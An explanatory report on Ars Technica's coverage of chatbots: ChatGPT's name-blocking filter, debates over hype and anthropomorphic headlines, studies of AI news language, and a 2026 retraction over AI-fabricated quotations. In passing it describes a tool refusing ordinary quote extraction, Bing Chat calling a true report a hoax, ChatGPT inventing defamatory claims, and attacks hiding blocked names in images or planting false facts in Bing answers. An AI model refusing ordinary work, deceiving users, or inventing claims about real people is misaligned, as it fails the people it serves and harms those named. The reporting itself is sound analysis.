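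Edwards posted his remark about "a superhuman liar" on 16 February, the day after Corfield's post. He has since deleted it.

### The names ChatGPT would not print

OpenAI had a cruder tool for false claims about real people, which Edwards wrote about in December 2024. The weekend before, users had noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, caused the same error. Edwards's article, "Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why", added Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza to the list.

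Willison (2024) relayed that the fault affected only the consumer ChatGPT apps and not OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses the same models. So the models could still produce the names, and the block must have been a content filter in the app. This also makes ChatGPT a poor source for the reason. The Independent asked it for the article *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* and got a vague list of possibilities that included "data biases" and "incomplete datasets".

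The likely reason is clear for two of the names. Hood had threatened to sue over the false bribery claim. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, citing a Washington Post article that did not exist. Turley told 404 Media that he had not sued OpenAI and the company had never contacted him.

The other four are harder to explain. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggested that Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, was on the list because he had written about using European privacy law to make OpenAI delete his data. Nobody seemed to know why Faber was on it, and Zittrain didn't know why he was either. OpenAI told the New York Times that a tool had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. By then the company had fixed the error, but Reddit users had already started conspiracy theories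 about a member of the Rothschild family.

Techdirt accused Edwards of falsely claiming to "know why", when he had little more than the same speculation as everyone else. Edwards replied in the comments that nothing in his report was false. He said the names were in a filter that dated from April 2023, after a settlement with Hood, and that the filter existed to stop ChatGPT "confabulating false information about people". He added that OpenAI read all his articles and had not disputed this one.

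Edwards was probably right about how the filter began. Techdirt recalled that a reader had found Hood's name breaking ChatGPT about a month after the mayor threatened to sue. But Hood's own account, that he dropped the case, is hard to reconcile with a settlement, and OpenAI's silence is not confirmation. The company's explanation for Mayer also concerned privacy, not defamation. Only two names on the list had a clear link to false claims by ChatGPT, so the headline's "we know why" was too strong.

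By blocking Hood's name, the filter kept ChatGPT from repeating the false claim that he went to prison. It also blocked every true statement about him, and about anyone else who shared a name on the list. One user quoted by The Independent concluded that ChatGPT would be "highly controlled" in the interests of people with the means to demand it. Some DAN users had said something similar about the earlier rules.

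According to a summary by TechSpot, Ars also warned that the filter let a stranger interrupt someone's session by hiding a blocked name in an image, because the app stopped at the name wherever it came from. Riedl had slipped a false fact into Bing's answers in a similar way. A website owner could also put a blocked name on a page to keep ChatGPT from processing it, though TechSpot remarked that not everyone would consider that a bad thing.

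## Whether the coverage informed readers or added to the hype

Ars published its stories about Bing Chat during a boom in chatbot news, and many journalists and journalism researchers disliked what they were reading. In late May 2023, CJR published the Tow Center's interviews with several of them.

Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, complained that coverage tended to follow whatever companies said their technology would do. Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher at Mozilla, has made much the same complaint about reporters. Princeton CITP's *CITP Researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI* quotes her from a guide that Kapoor, one of the critics of the GPT-4 study, helped to write. The Tow Center's figures fit the complaint, since Microsoft's announcement of Bing Chat drew more attention than any other chatbot story, as The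 Decoder pointed out.

Nick Diakopoulos of Northwestern University worried about "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI". People already had an image of robots from films, and he wanted reporters to be more critical instead of reinforcing it. Many readers knew little else about AI. In a Fox News poll that April, about half of voters said they were not very or not at all familiar with programs like ChatGPT.

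Burrell, who had also talked to Metz about jailbreakers, objected to reporters writing that chatbots think, know and innovate. Her example was a New York Times story about Bing's chatbot wanting to "be alive". The Times headline put the chatbot's words in quotation marks, so the newspaper could say it had reported the output accurately. But readers who don't know that such a program continues a conversation in whatever direction it has taken could easily read the quotation as a sincere statement of what the chatbot wanted. Paris Martineau, a reporter at The Information, suggested that newsrooms ban anthropomorphism, which means describing machines as if they had human thoughts or feelings. She blamed lost advertising income, smaller newsrooms and the need for web traffic more than careless reporters.

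Nobody in the article mentioned Ars. Most of the Ars stories described so far don't seem to have originated with companies. They began with pranksters on Twitter, a Stanford student, academics testing GPT-4 and a school district in Iowa. In July 2023 Ars also quoted Willison's criticism of OpenAI's silence about its updates. However, most of these stories are known because Willison linked to them, and he had little reason to link to a routine product announcement. The Ars reports on the launches of ChatGPT and Bing Chat are the most likely to have repeated companies' claims, but too little is known about either to judge.

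### Bing Chat "loses its mind"

The complaint about verbs is a stronger criticism of Ars. On 14 February 2023, it ran a story about the chatbot's denial of its leaked instructions under the headline "AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article". Mikio Braun, a machine-learning specialist, linked to it in a thread about hype, where he wrote that reports that the chatbot was "unhinged" or "depressed" were "the Eliza effect in its purest form" and also "great PR" (Braun, 2023). ELIZA, a 1960s program, imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements back into questions. Some users confided in it anyway, and the tendency to attribute a mind to a program is named after it.

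Most readers of a technology site probably took "loses its mind" as a joke, but Ars had used a similar figure of speech four days earlier, when it wrote that Bing Chat "spills its secrets". In Braun's post, the link preview consisted of the headline and a sentence in which the chatbot called the report a hoax by someone "who wants to harm me or my service". Anyone who read only the preview saw the joke and the chatbot's description of itself as a victim, with no explanation of either.

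It is less obvious that this was good publicity, because Microsoft was selling a search engine, and one that accuses a reporter of forgery is hard to recommend. Bareis (2026) gives an argument for Braun's view in *Ask Me Anything*. He examined company websites, statements by prominent technology figures and New York Times articles published up to August 2024, and he counts panic about the "weird and eerie" side of chatbots among the building blocks of the hype. He argues that hype needs an audience to spread it, and that an alarmed audience can do that as well as an enthusiastic one. This seems plausible, but it is an interpretation of texts, and neither he nor Braun shows that such stories won Microsoft any users.

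Edwards had made Braun's main objection himself. On 16 February, two days after the headline, he called it "deeply manipulative" to suggest that the chatbot feels things as a person does. The remark came in the same statement as his "superhuman liar" comment, which Willison (2023) reposted that day. Edwards was probably thinking mainly of Microsoft, but his criticism applies equally to headlines. It is unknown who wrote this one, but at many news sites editors write the headlines.

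Edwards's explanatory reporting is a better answer to the critics. Diakopoulos wanted reporters to explain how a chatbot produces its text. Edwards had done so in an early April explainer, using the example "Mary had a," about seven weeks before the Tow Center's article appeared.

A headline and the reporting under or beside it can give opposite impressions, and people who don't click see only the headline. Those who open the article may still misunderstand it. Tech Newsday summarized the 14 February article and still took the chatbot's output for a confession, although that may have been entirely due to its own carelessness. A headline can also carry the caution itself. In July 2023, Ars put experts' doubts that GPT-4 had declined in the headline, where people who never opened the article would see them.

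Critics have mostly assumed how much harm a phrase like "loses its mind" does, though this is an empirical question. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that words such as "think" and "understand" encourage audiences to infer abilities that the systems lack, which helps produce the misperceptions that hype depends on. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording changes what readers believe.

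In one study, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half the packets used human-like wording, and the other half covered the same content without it. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, people answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The wording made no substantial difference to their answers. Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views did shift, so the short reading session alone doesn't explain the lack of an effect in the main groups.

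This is fairly good evidence that verbs matter less than the critics supposed, but it doesn't fully address Braun's complaint. The participants read long, neutral explainers, whereas people often see a headline without the article, and the headline is often a joke. The main questions were about AI's effects and who should be held responsible for them, so a reader could come to believe that Bing Chat was upset without changing any of those answers. Hou and colleagues also leave open whether years of such language have an effect that one session does not.

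### How popular news sites changed after ChatGPT

Computer scientists at Umeå University and a political scientist at Uppsala University studied how the wider press covered AI in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. Ars was not among the sites, so the results don't show whether its coverage informed readers or added to the hype.

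The researchers ran the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI through a program that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes and who plays which part in it. In a sentence about artists warning against AI images, for instance, it would mark a warning, with the artists as the speakers. This let the researchers count sentences in which AI is the one thinking or speaking, not just sentences that contain both "AI" and "think".

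Coverage grew from an average of 132 articles a month to 842, a little over sixfold. The paper's abstract gives the increase as tenfold, but the monthly figures fit the size of the collection and are safer to use. They may still be somewhat high, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones. The JRC (2025), the European Commission's research service, found similar timing in a much larger collection of 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI from January 2022 to July 2025, with early peaks in January and May 2023.

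The tone also became more worried. The share of articles that mentioned danger or risk rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Part of that rise could be due to length, since articles after the release mentioned AI a third more often and so had more chances to mention a danger. But danger also took up a larger share of everything the program labelled, which length can't explain. Two of the researchers then read 400 of the danger-related sentences. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the release and about two thirds of those from after it. Some of the increase came from specific worries such as fraud, but references to vague threats, which critics like Diakopoulos had complained about, also roughly doubled.

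More surprisingly, the share of anthropomorphic sentences, those that cast AI as a thinker or speaker, fell from 3.22% to 2.33%. Their number still rose from 190 to 1,011 because there was so much more coverage, so an ordinary newspaper reader would have met far more of this language.

Much of the relative fall seems to come from one cliché. In the summer and autumn of 2022, news sites kept publishing pictures of what "AI thinks" a celebrity will look like at 50 or 60, and sentences about them made up more than a fifth of the earlier total. Removing these sentences from both periods, using the researchers' hand counts, leaves a smaller fall, from roughly 2.5% to 2.2%. The popular press probably became little more careful about attributing thoughts to machines. It started attributing them to a new machine, and "AI said" became much more common.

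The researchers' two readers often disagreed about what counted as anthropomorphism. The one with a computer science background more often saw an established technical term, or nothing unusual, where the social scientist saw a machine described as a person. If news readers differ in the same way, Ars's technical audience may have been less likely than most to take "loses its mind" literally. The method would almost certainly have missed that headline anyway, because it counted sentences in which the subject that thought or spoke was "AI", and the headline's subject was Bing Chat.

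*AI as We Describe It* (2025), a study of how people discuss language models in health, found a moderate level of language describing the models as human-like in news stories, with fewer extreme cases than on TikTok or Reddit. The press offices of research institutions used such language the least.

### The retraction of February 2026

On 13 February 2026, three years after the Bing Chat stories, Ars published invented quotations in an article about an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used Python charting library, had rejected a code contribution from the agent, and a post attacking him then appeared on its website. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh recounts that he soon noticed Ars had attributed sentences to his blog that he never wrote, and that nobody from Ars had contacted him.

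Ars removed the article after less than two hours, according to the retraction notice reproduced in MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026). TheWrap puts the removal two days later, when the editor's note appeared. In that note, Fisher called the quotations "a serious failure of our standards" and apologized to readers. He said Ars had also apologized to Shambaugh, its rules forbade unlabelled AI-generated material, and a review of recent work had found no other problems. 404 Media first reported the retraction in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

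Edwards took the blame the same day. In a statement printed at length in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*, he said that he was ill with COVID and had tried an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's post for his outline. The tool refused because the post described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, ended up with a paraphrase in his notes, and put it in the article without checking it against the blog. He said that his co-author, Kyle Orland, "had no role in this error" and had trusted him to supply accurate quotations. When Harrison Dupré reported his dismissal, she noted that Ars had changed his biography to the past tense by 28 February.

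Shambaugh had instead guessed that a chatbot couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI programs, and made up something plausible. Techdirt's *Ars Technica Retracts Story Featuring Fake Quotes Made Up By AI* also blames the blocking. Edwards's account is more worrying for careful users, because he says ChatGPT had the full text and he still came away with the wrong words. Giving a model the source is a sensible precaution against confabulation, but the model can still rephrase it.

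One of the false quotations had Shambaugh warning that AI agents could research individuals and publish personalized narratives about them at scale. That is close to his actual view, as his own post warns of targeted harassment by people running a hundred agents, so the quotation's meaning would have given an editor no reason to doubt it. Only a search of the blog for the exact words, which takes a few seconds, would have caught the error. Other uses of AI are much harder to check. The blog post *Ars Technica's AI-Fabricated Quotes* (2026) gives the example of a table of numbers that a model has gathered from many pages, which makes it difficult to trace any one number to its source.

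More editing does not replace that search. Rosenbaum (2026) admits in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that his book *The Future of Truth* went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, yet he later found 26 quotations in it that did not hold up. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, lists similar mistakes, including one in which The New York Times printed an AI summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as his own words. Edwards had explained the problem to the public for years, so he knew he needed the check that he skipped.

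Commentators disagreed about how Ars handled the faulty story. MediaPost called Fisher's response honourable, while Aftermath objected that Ars had taken the story down, when news organizations normally correct such stories and leave them up. Removing it kept the false quotations from spreading further, but Fisher's note did not repeat them, so readers had to learn from Shambaugh and 404 Media what Shambaugh had supposedly said.

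The episode is weak evidence about the articles of 2022 and 2023. The error arose because a chatbot came between the source and the reporter's notes, and nothing suggests that Edwards worked that way three years earlier. ChatGPT didn't exist when Ars reported on prompt injection in September 2022. Fisher's review doesn't clear the early articles either, since he described it only as covering recent work. A search of Edwards's older work for fabricated quotations could settle the matter, but none of the accounts of his dismissal describes one. A freelance reporter did such a search of the newsletter of Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor of the Dutch newspaper NRC, and found fabricated quotations in 15 of 53 posts, according to CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026).

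The quotations held up where outsiders could check them. Willison reposted on his blog several remarks that Ars had attributed to him, which strongly suggests he made them. Microsoft had also confirmed that the leaked Bing Chat instructions were real.
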